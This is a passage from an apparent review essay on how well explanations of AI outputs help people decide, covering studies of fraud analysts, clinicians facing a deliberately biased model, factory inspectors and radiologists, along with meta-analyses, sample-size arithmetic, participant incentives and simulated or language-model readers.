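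In interviews after the experiment, one analyst said they ignored explanations that did not make sense and worked faster as a result. Another carefully checked them against the order. All three wanted explanations they could easily verify or that matched their team's usual practice. One suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so that analysts could see the important details without scrolling.

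### How much three analysts can show

Because there were only three analysts, the researchers randomly assigned orders, rather than people, to conditions. They ran the conditions in sequence, first showing the order details, then adding the score, and then adding explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the two placebos.

This order makes some results hard to interpret. Analysts caught about half the frauds in the first two stages but between 30% and 41% in every condition of the third, including the placebos. Explanations of any kind may have distracted them, or they may have become tired or less suspicious as the experiment went on. SHAP may also have slowed them the most only because explanations were still new to them. The statistical models adjusted for differences between the analysts, but this can't remove the effect of order.

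Two weaknesses apply specifically to the delay. At least some analysts seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would at work, and none received feedback that might have taught them when to ignore an explanation. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these explanations did not quickly make these analysts much better, but it can't show what would happen after months of use.

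Amarasinghe and colleagues present the contrast with the 2021 experiment as proof that small design choices can change a study's conclusions. The contrast is weaker for explanations than they suggest, since neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The results differ most clearly on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in the later study.

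The share of fraudulent orders alone can't easily explain that reversal. If analysts had made errors at the same rates on fraudulent and legitimate orders as in 2021, but only 15% of orders had been fraudulent, they would have been right about 77% of the time without the score and 72% with it. But they might have used the score differently with a mix of orders that matched their experience. The researchers changed several features of the study at once, so they can't tell which one mattered.

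### Explanations of a biased diagnosis

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model, in a larger trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Everyone diagnosed two cases unaided and six with an AI's ratings, and a random half also saw heatmaps of the areas in the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

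A deliberately biased model produced the ratings for three of the six cases. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one such model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age that are unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the heatmap highlighted the collar bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

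| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | AI-only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, about a third of the loss caused by the bias would have remained. With the standard model, heatmaps seem to have added 1.5 points. Participants saw both models, so the odd heatmaps from the biased model may have made them less willing to use the sensible ones from the standard model.

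These heatmaps gave clinicians at most a reason to distrust the AI and did not help them with the diagnosis. Clinicians had to realize that highlighted bones meant the AI had made a mistake, and Jabbour stresses that a heatmap can help only clinicians who understand it.

A smaller study of brain scans also found little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Only the first gain was statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the conditions in that order, so even the final 0.8-point gain might have come from looking at the scans again.

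### When each condition has different cases

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, on overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. They did this without AI, with a "black-box" AI that suggested where arousals began, and with a "white-box" AI that also explained its suggestions. The AI was available either from the start or only as a final check on their manual scoring.

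When scorers used the AI as a final check, their median performance in locating arousals was about 30% better with the white box than with the black box, but they also took longer. Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

However, each AI condition used a different patient's recording. In the final-check conditions, the AI had detected 95% of the arousals in the white-box recording but only 85% in the black-box recording. Some of the 30% improvement may therefore come from better suggestions or a recording that was easier to score. Kraft and colleagues could have avoided this by having half the scorers check each recording with the white box and the other half check it with the black box.

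The white box also combined several aids: the signals that had influenced the AI, its confidence at each moment, the threshold for reporting an arousal, and the most likely starting point. A confidence curve alone might have shown scorers which suggestions to check. If the recordings were comparable, the experiment can support a claim about the combined aids, but not about feature attribution.

Language models create a related difficulty, because asking for a longer explanation can change the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and three received advice GPT-4 had written in different formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no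 explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

But GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% with the short format, so the radiologists' gain could have come partly from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant, but this also removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

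A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, worked less well than step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that wrong diagnosis in at least 63% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning. To separate the effect of reading an explanation from the effect of generating it on the model's answer, researchers could have the model reason once, then show one group the full text and another only the final diagnosis.

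### Why heatmaps helped factory workers

The strongest positive results with professionals come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. In 2024, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen part of each group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

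| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards (or X-rays with lesions) that people caught and the share of sound ones they passed. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3 to 12 points for the workers' gain and 1 to 8 for the radiologists'. Neither group took longer with heatmaps.

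Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps helped professionals follow good advice and overrule bad advice. The factory results fit that conclusion, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps than without. They caught 90.4% of X-rays with lesions with or without heatmaps, so their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms.

Even in the factory, most of the benefit came from accepting good advice. The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on five of the 200 boards, and that workers with heatmaps averaged about ten more correct decisions where the AI was right and about half a decision more where it was wrong. The X-ray AI also made five mistakes, so the radiologists' results on wrong advice depend on very few images.

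Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy 7 points below that of the AI alone, which reached 95.6%, so they could have improved considerably by following the AI more often. Nobody had told them how accurate it was. An extra condition that gave workers the AI's accuracy would have been useful, because knowing it might have persuaded them to overrule the AI less often.

At least in the factory, the heatmaps probably helped workers check the AI's suggestions as well as persuading them. A low score meant that a board might have a defect somewhere, but a heatmap showed where to look. The worker could then compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board, which everyone had on the screen. As with the highlighted path through a maze, checking the AI's suggestion took much less effort than doing the whole task, in this case inspecting the entire board.

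An additional experiment supports this account. When online participants without factory experience did the same inspection task, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the workers, so the benefit seems to depend little on professional knowledge. A radiologist, by contrast, has no picture of the same patient without the lesion and must still interpret a highlighted patch on an X-ray.

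Senoner and colleagues had no placebo group, such as one given heatmaps in the wrong places. A group given a simple box around the suspected defect would have shown whether people need a heatmap.

### Tests inside running businesses

In the experiments above, the participants' decisions did not affect real orders, patients or products. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each store. The experiment compared recommendations from a model that employees could interpret with recommendations from a similarly accurate black box. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the black box than from the interpretable model, and made better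 decisions with it.

The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They describe "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate their understanding of the model or the business. Seeing how the model worked seems to have given experienced staff reasons to reject good advice, whereas in many of the online experiments explanations encouraged people to accept too much advice.

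The interviews also suggest that the black box succeeded partly because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. Employees who felt unsure may have trusted those colleagues' judgement. The experiment compared two models rather than one model with and without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the difference came from interpretability. To find out, the company could have hidden the interpretable model's workings from a random group of employees, while giving everyone its recommendations and the same account of how it was developed.

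In a second retail case, Zara managers often departed from a pricing tool's recommendations when they had too many to check, according to IESE Business School. After Zara revised its dashboards to give managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. This feedback explained the results of the managers' decisions, not the AI's output. The findings come from usage data from seven sales campaigns, so they are also weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized comparison.

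Online shops can run much larger experiments because software can randomly decide what each visitor sees. In *Explicit Factor Models for Explainable Recommendation* (2014), Yongfeng Zhang and colleagues tested explanations of mobile-phone recommendations on users of a web browser. One group saw explanations that named a feature of the phone likely to matter to them. A second group saw a stock line saying that other people had viewed the phone, which served much like a placebo, and a third saw no explanation. The first group clicked most often.

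But a click shows only that a recommendation attracted someone. Suppose that, for every 1,000 visitors, explanations raise the number of phones sold from 40 to 50 but also raise the number returned from 4 to 14. Customers keep 36 phones either way, so the explanations mainly add deliveries. To find out whether explanations help people choose, a shop should therefore also record returns, complaints and later satisfaction.

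### What realism makes harder to control

Realistic conditions can reveal effects that a simplified task would hide. The fraud score saved time mainly by reducing escalations, and accuracy was a misleading measure of what the analysts' mistakes cost. Professionals' habits and confidence also affect how they use an explanation, as they did for the fashion company's employees.

But professionals are scarce. Only three fraud analysts were available for that job, so the researchers could not have recruited a separate group for each condition. Colleagues also talk to each other, so someone who learns from an explanation can pass the lesson to people who are supposed to be working without it.

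In a live system, researchers may also be unable to tell whether a decision was right. If an analyst blocks a real order, the retailer may never learn whether the customer was honest. The fraud experiments avoided this problem by using past orders whose outcomes were known. Using old cases also lets researchers safely give clinicians a biased model, which would be unsafe with a patient waiting for treatment.

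A company can combine the two approaches. It can first test its own staff on past cases, with and without the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest letting analysts practise under each condition and receive feedback before measuring their performance. The company could then randomly switch explanations on for some teams and off for others in their daily work over several months.

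## Reviews, meta-analyses and the sample size an effect needs

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers who want to combine studies of explanations first have to exclude those that had nothing to compare the explanation with. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 235 reports of experiments that tested a common type of explanation and measured how well people did a task. Of these, 82 (35%) had neither an unaided nor an AI-only group.

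### How often the comparison is missing

That 35% is a minimum. Haag gave only one reason for excluding each report, so some reports excluded on other grounds may also have lacked a comparison. The search also left out studies that measured only satisfaction or trust. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), which argues for better user studies, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies of any kind. It reports that most of the studies did not compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations, and that most had participants and settings unlike those of real use.

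Many papers on AI explanations don't test them with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. Only 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation with people. The true share must be higher, because a paper can describe a user study without using one of these phrases in its abstract, and Pičulin and colleagues found almost five times as many papers with user studies. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%.

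Some of the 128 tests were also very weak. Thirteen papers didn't give the number of participants. Others only asked people whether they found the output explainable, or compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. A comparison with an obviously worse explanation has a baseline but provides little evidence about whether the new explanation is useful.

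Medical research has similar gaps. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail. It excluded 84 for having no user study, 39 for not evaluating the explanation and 19 for describing the study incompletely.

One likely reason is that researchers get more credit for inventing explanation methods than for testing them. Srinivas's *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* describes a survey of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. Most of them proposed new methods, and very few dealt with evaluation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found that about half of the publications were technical papers with a user study added on.

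### Effects against unaided people and against AI alone

Haag's meta-analysis included 27 reports covering 33 studies, all on tasks where each decision was right or wrong. People who had an AI with explanations did better than unaided people by a standardized mean difference of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and better than people who had an AI without explanations by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, as they did in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, these effects correspond to about 5 points and 1 point of accuracy.

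A researcher who leaves out the AI-only group will therefore, on average, report an effect almost six times as large as the explanation's own contribution. The two averages come from partly different studies, so the difference between them isn't exactly the prediction's contribution, but the prediction clearly accounts for most of the gain.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias. A study got a worse rating if, for instance, it was unclear how the researchers had assigned people to groups, or if they had excluded people after assigning them.

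| Risk of bias | Effect of explanations against AI-only | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so the last figure is uncertain. Without those four, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with unaided people, by contrast, the studies with a low risk of bias found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). A flaw that adds 0.1 to the result matters little when the true effect is 0.5, but can account for the whole result when the true effect is close to zero.

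The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with AI-only groups, the average effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The intervals overlap widely.

An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles found similar averages, though it had much less data on the comparison with AI-only groups. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated an effect of 0.59 against unaided people and 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) against AI-only groups. They counted a confidence figure as an explanation, whereas Haag counted it as part of the AI-only condition. Bansal and colleagues' large experiment showed the AI's confidence to its baseline group, so Schemmer and colleagues' comparison with AI-only groups did not include it.

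Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably lie. For explanations compared with AI-only, it runs from −0.59 to 0.74. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular explanation, which might help a lot or do real harm.

### Why people with AI help can do worse than the AI

Other meta-analyses look for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from just over 100 experiments. Each effect size measures the difference in one comparison, and an experiment with several conditions or outcomes can supply many. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.23.

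In October 2026, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor that updates itself. AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers on a schedule. The first release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. It leaves out simple predictive models and simulated AIs, so it excludes most of the kinds of system that researchers have used to test explanations.

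| Meta-analysis | AI help against unaided | With explanation against AI-only | Human with AI against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 | 0.07 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | – | −0.23 |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | 0.09 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | – | −0.35 |

In the first column, Schemmer and colleagues and Haag each combined studies in which the AI always gave explanations, but in the other two sets of studies it gave them only sometimes.

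The three columns are consistent with each other. In the invented study with four conditions, people got 70% right unaided, 78% with the AI's output and 81% with a real explanation added. If the AI alone would have got 84% and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the group with explanations is 1.1 standard deviations ahead of unaided people, 0.3 ahead of people who saw only the AI's output and 0.3 behind the AI itself. The negative figure means that people with AI help still reject too much good advice to match the AI, not that explanations do harm.

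In the 2026 data, gains over unaided people were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that explanations caused the larger gains, because the experiments with and without them also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory, and they tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

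Feedback might affect whether explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis were told the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together did better by 0.30, although the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

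The idea is plausible, since people can learn from feedback which explanations go with wrong answers. But only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every case and still found no significant benefit from explanations over the prediction alone. A study that randomly varied both feedback and explanations could settle the question.

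### How many participants a study needs

The choice of baseline also determines how large a study has to be. Suppose each group has n people, and measure the difference between their averages in units of the spread of individual scores. By chance alone, this difference varies with a standard error of √(2/n). Researchers usually call a result significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, they need a true effect d that lies a further 0.84 standard errors out. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives

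n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d² people per group.

| Effect (d) | Where it comes from | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Explanations against unaided | 58 |
| 0.28 | Against AI-only, high risk of bias | 200 |
| 0.09 | Against AI-only, all studies | About 1,940 |
| 0.05 | Against AI-only, low risk of bias | About 6,270 |

A study with 58 people per group is large enough to show that an AI with explanations helps, but far too small to show what the explanations add. If their true effect is 0.09, such a study has about an 8% chance of a significant result. The measured effect would have to be at least 0.36 to reach significance, which is four times the true effect. Significant results from small studies therefore tend to overstate the effect, even if the researchers did nothing wrong.

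Many of the best-known experiments have too few participants to detect small effects reliably. An experiment with about 100 people per condition, such as Bansal and colleagues', has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.4 standard deviations. With 36 per group, as in Silva and colleagues' test of seven kinds of explanation, the effect has to be about 0.66.

Researchers should plan for the smallest effect that would matter to someone deciding whether to use the explanation, so some studies need fewer than 1,940 people per group. If a bank would add explanations only for a gain of at least 2 percentage points, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the relevant effect is 0.2 and 392 people per group are enough. Researchers also have good reason to expect an effect larger than 0.09 from explanations that make the AI's answer easy to check, such as the highlighted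 paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes.

### More decisions from each person

Individual scores vary because people differ in skill and because of luck on the particular cases. Giving each person more cases reduces the variation from luck but not the variation from skill. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points, all cases are equally hard, and an explanation adds 2 points for everyone.

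| Cases per person | Spread of scores | Standardized effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7 points | 0.13 | 960 |
| 30 | 11.2 points | 0.18 | 490 |
| 100 | 9.1 points | 0.22 | 320 |
| No limit | 8.0 points | 0.25 | 250 |

Going from 10 to 30 cases per person halves the number of people needed, but adding more cases never brings it below 250. The table also shows that the same 2-point gain produces a standardized mean difference almost twice as large with 100 cases per person as with 10, so meta-analyses should ideally report the gain in percentage points as well.

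Treating every decision as if it came from a different person makes the confidence interval too narrow. In this example, 30 decisions by one person carry about as much information as 15 decisions by 15 different people. The same mistake affected Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 estimate of how much explanations added to accuracy.

Adding cases helps less with measuring overreliance, because only cases where the AI is wrong count. If all participants see the same few mistakes, recruiting more people can't show whether the result would hold for other mistakes.

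### Using the same people in both conditions

Each participant works in one condition in a between-person design and in all of them in a within-person design, where differences in skill largely cancel out. If r is the correlation between people's scores in two conditions, a within-person study needs 15.68(1 − r) ÷ d² people in total. For an effect of d = 0.09 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 970 people, compared with about 3,870 in a between-person study, though each of the 970 has to do the task twice.

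The drawback of testing each participant in both conditions is that people carry what they learn in the first into the second. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 78% to 82%, and people keep half of that gain after the explanations are removed. Half the participants start without explanations and score 78%, then 82% with them. The other half start with explanations and score 82%, then 80% without them. The averages are 82% with explanations and 79% without, so the measured gain is 3 points instead of 4.

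Randomizing the order corrects for ordinary practice or tiredness, which affects both orders alike, but not for what participants learn only from the explanation. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag both left within-person studies out of their averages for this reason, which removed another 47 reports from Haag's. Those exclusions probably ruled out many studies of professionals, who are often too few to divide into groups.

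Researchers who have to use a within-person design can randomize the order of the conditions and report the first half separately. Nobody has changed condition by then, so the first half is a between-person experiment, though a less precise one. If its result differs clearly from the overall result, the first condition probably affected how participants behaved in the second.

### No significant difference and no difference

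A small study will usually find no significant difference even when the explanation has an effect. Readers often take such a result to mean that the explanation makes no difference, but researchers need an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter.

To test for equivalence, researchers choose a margin, ideally before collecting data, such as 0.2 in either direction. They then test whether the effect is significantly below the upper limit and significantly above the lower one. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

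The two meta-analyses of explanations show how a significance test differs from an equivalence test. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues found a non-significant effect of 0.07 against AI-only groups and summarized it as no effect. But they couldn't have claimed equivalence with a margin of 0.2, because the 90% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.26. Haag's effect of 0.09 is significant, and even its 95% interval ends at 0.16, so the average effect is different from zero but, with the same margin, too small to matter.

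An equivalence test also needs a large sample. With a margin of 0.2 and a true effect of zero, researchers need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. In a smaller study, they can still report the confidence interval and which effects it rules out, as Baer and colleagues did for partly correct heatmaps.

### Paying people to care about the answer

Sample size calculations assume that participants take the task seriously. Suppose a study pays a flat $2 for 30 cases. A participant who accepts the AI's answer after five seconds per case earns $48 an hour, while one who spends half a minute per case, reading the explanation, earns $8 an hour. If most participants choose the faster approach, the study will find no effect of explanations, whatever their quality.

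*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with an AI. Of the 88 that described a payment scheme, only 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. Most often, the papers gave no reason for the amount paid. The review proposes a procedure for designing and recording payments, with a reporting template and a public collection of reusable schemes. *From the Lab to the Field* (Khadar and Kaur, 2026) also discusses the role of motivation in rigorous user studies.

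The size of a bonus can change a study's result. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study overrelied on the AI less when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 data, online workers tended to gain less from AI help than other participants. Low motivation is one possible reason, but the two groups also did different tasks.

A bonus can discourage people from looking at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. They overruled the AI's most profitable recommendation more often if the explanations showed that it marked down women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were framed as purely financial,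 so they seem to have wanted to avoid uncomfortable knowledge rather than to save effort.

A bonus should reward what the real job rewards, and every group should get the same offer. If the job has conflicting goals, such as profit and fairness, researchers could test more than one bonus scheme.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis before they collect data. This matters especially in studies of explanations, because they usually measure many outcomes. If an explanation has no effect on accuracy, overreliance, speed, trust or satisfaction, and the five are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 23%. A researcher who then writes the paper about that outcome will report an effect that doesn't exist.

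Researchers have similar freedom in choosing rules for excluding participants. Shymanski and colleagues discarded almost half of the test attempts in their chess study, and different rules might have given a different result. Readers can trust such exclusions more if the researchers published the rules beforehand.

Preregistration is still uncommon in many of the fields that study explanations, so Haag rated studies without a published plan as having a low risk of bias if nothing else was wrong. The effect of 0.05 in these low-risk studies may therefore be slightly too high. Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their two meta-analyses.

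Researchers may discover something important that their plan didn't cover. Spillner and colleagues noticed how little time people spent on explanations, and they rightly labelled the new analysis as exploratory so that others would know it still needed a test.

Researchers can check such choices afterwards if the data are shared. Berger and colleagues found few public datasets and asked researchers to share every participant's individual decisions. Others could then use these decisions to study how people learn to use explanations over a session, which averages don't show.

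### Whether such studies cost too much

A study with 3,870 online participants at $3 each would cost about $11,600 in payments, which many companies and some university groups could afford. Recruiting that many radiologists to test one heatmap is unrealistic. Chen and Talwalkar found their own user studies time-consuming and concluded that rigorous evaluation in realistic settings is important but hard.

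An AI-only group also takes little extra work, because the researchers have already built the system and only have to hide the explanation. They don't need more participants either, since a study with 100 people can show the explanation to only 50 of them. The estimate of what the explanation adds will be imprecise. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its 95% confidence interval will extend about 4 points either side. But without the AI-only group, the researchers couldn't estimate the explanation's effect at all.

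Using untested explanations can also waste time. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud experiment, SHAP explanations added 16 seconds per order without measurably improving decisions. At 1,000 orders a day, that delay would add up to more than four hours of analysts' time.

Teams can save money by screening explanations before they run the full experiment. As Hullman recommends, they can run a small pilot in which people decide unaided, to check whether there is room for improvement. Some may also use simulated users to discard the weakest designs, and lay participants can reveal whether a display is confusing. Only the few explanations that pass these checks need a large study or scarce professionals.

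Several sites can also share one study. If ten hospitals each assign 40 doctors to the AI-only condition and 40 to the condition with explanations, they have 400 doctors per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.2. Each hospital should randomize its own doctors so that differences between hospitals don't distort the comparison. The hospitals would also learn how much the effect varies between them.

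Small studies can contribute to a later meta-analysis if they report the average, the spread and the number of people in each condition. These are easy to report, but Haag had to exclude eight reports that omitted the spread, after asking for it and not receiving it.

Some teams will still have the resources for only one small study. They can use it to find misreadings and design faults, and they can report the difference between conditions with its confidence interval. They should also limit their conclusions to the people they tested. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) gives examples of how to do this, such as writing "participants preferred" one kind of explanation instead of "people prefer" it.

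## Simulated users and AI auditors in place of people

Researchers can also put a program in the user's place. The program does the task with the AI's output alone and again with the explanation added, and the difference between its scores is the explanation's incremental effect on that program. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Researchers can clear the program's memory between conditions, so it can work on the same cases both times without carrying over what it has learned. The results are informative about people only to the extent that the program resembles them.

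### Programs trained on what participants would see

An early version of this method was meant for choosing which explanations to test on people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on what a participant would see, such as a case, a prediction and a SHAP display, together with the right answers to the task. They then tested the model on new cases. If it did no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably held little information useful for the task.

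The researchers gave two of the same tasks to online participants, with 20 people in each condition. In one task, people said whether raising a certain feature would raise the model's output. In the other, they had to detect a fault in which missing ages had been replaced with the average age. This fault came from Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists. Everyone answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

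| Correct answers | Effect of a feature: program | Effect of a feature: people | Faulty ages: program | Faulty ages: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |

The program correctly identified which explanations helped people most. LIME was by far the best for the first task and the worst of the three for the second, so a general ranking of explanation methods would have been misleading.

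But the program's scores were much higher than people's. Extra practice doesn't account for this, because with LIME the program already got 94.5% right on the first task after 16 examples. Small gains in the program's score were also a poor guide to whether people would improve. SHAP added 4.6 points to the program's score on the first task, while people scored 7.2 points lower with it. With 20 people per group, though, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on large differences between simulated scores.

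The human results also add a comparison missing from Kaur and colleagues' inquiry, where everyone had charts. People with SHAP or additive-model charts detected the faulty ages far more often than people who saw only predictions. However, unlike the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' inquiry, they had practised looking for that fault.

The method can wrongly reject an explanation that contains little information about the answer itself. Guo and colleagues point out that such an explanation may still help people make better use of what they already know, for example by indicating that the model is unreliable.

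### Language models as readers of explanations

A language model can stand in for a participant without any training on the task, because it can follow written instructions. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues collected 2,730 judgments from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The same two models had written the narratives, of up to 200 words, that explained each forecast's SHAP values.

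In every comparison below, the models saw the forecast, the data behind it and the SHAP values, whether or not they also saw the narrative. The experiments therefore measure what a narrative adds to SHAP values, which are already an explanation.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
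| Say how the forecast would change if three inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a forecast from sound data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a forecast from altered data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows were not statistically significant. The second experiment also had a placebo condition, in which the models read a narrative about a different week and were right 45.8% of the time.

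Average confidence in that experiment was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the swapped one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. The evidence for this is modest, because the rise with swapped narratives was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment adding a real narrative to the same information did not significantly raise confidence.

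The accuracy results are also weaker evidence of no benefit than they appear. The models had to place each error in one of four size ranges, and 29 of the 60 errors fell in the same range. Always choosing that range would have given 48.3% accuracy, slightly higher than the models achieved with any display in the first two experiments. A reader who can barely do a task may be unable to use even a good explanation of it. Accuracy also rose from 39.2% in the first experiment to 47.9% in the second with what appears to be the same display, including a real narrative. That difference is larger than any effect of the narratives in the first four rows.

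The result for altered data is much clearer. The researchers altered the household's past consumption figures, making them too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting model on them. The narratives described the resulting SHAP values as if nothing were wrong. Models that read the narratives flagged only half as many of the bad forecasts (p = 0.0003). They also flagged fewer of the good ones, so part of the effect was a general shift towards calling forecasts reliable. But the gap between how often they flagged bad and good forecasts also shrank, from 25 percentage points to about 13, so they were worse at telling the two apart.

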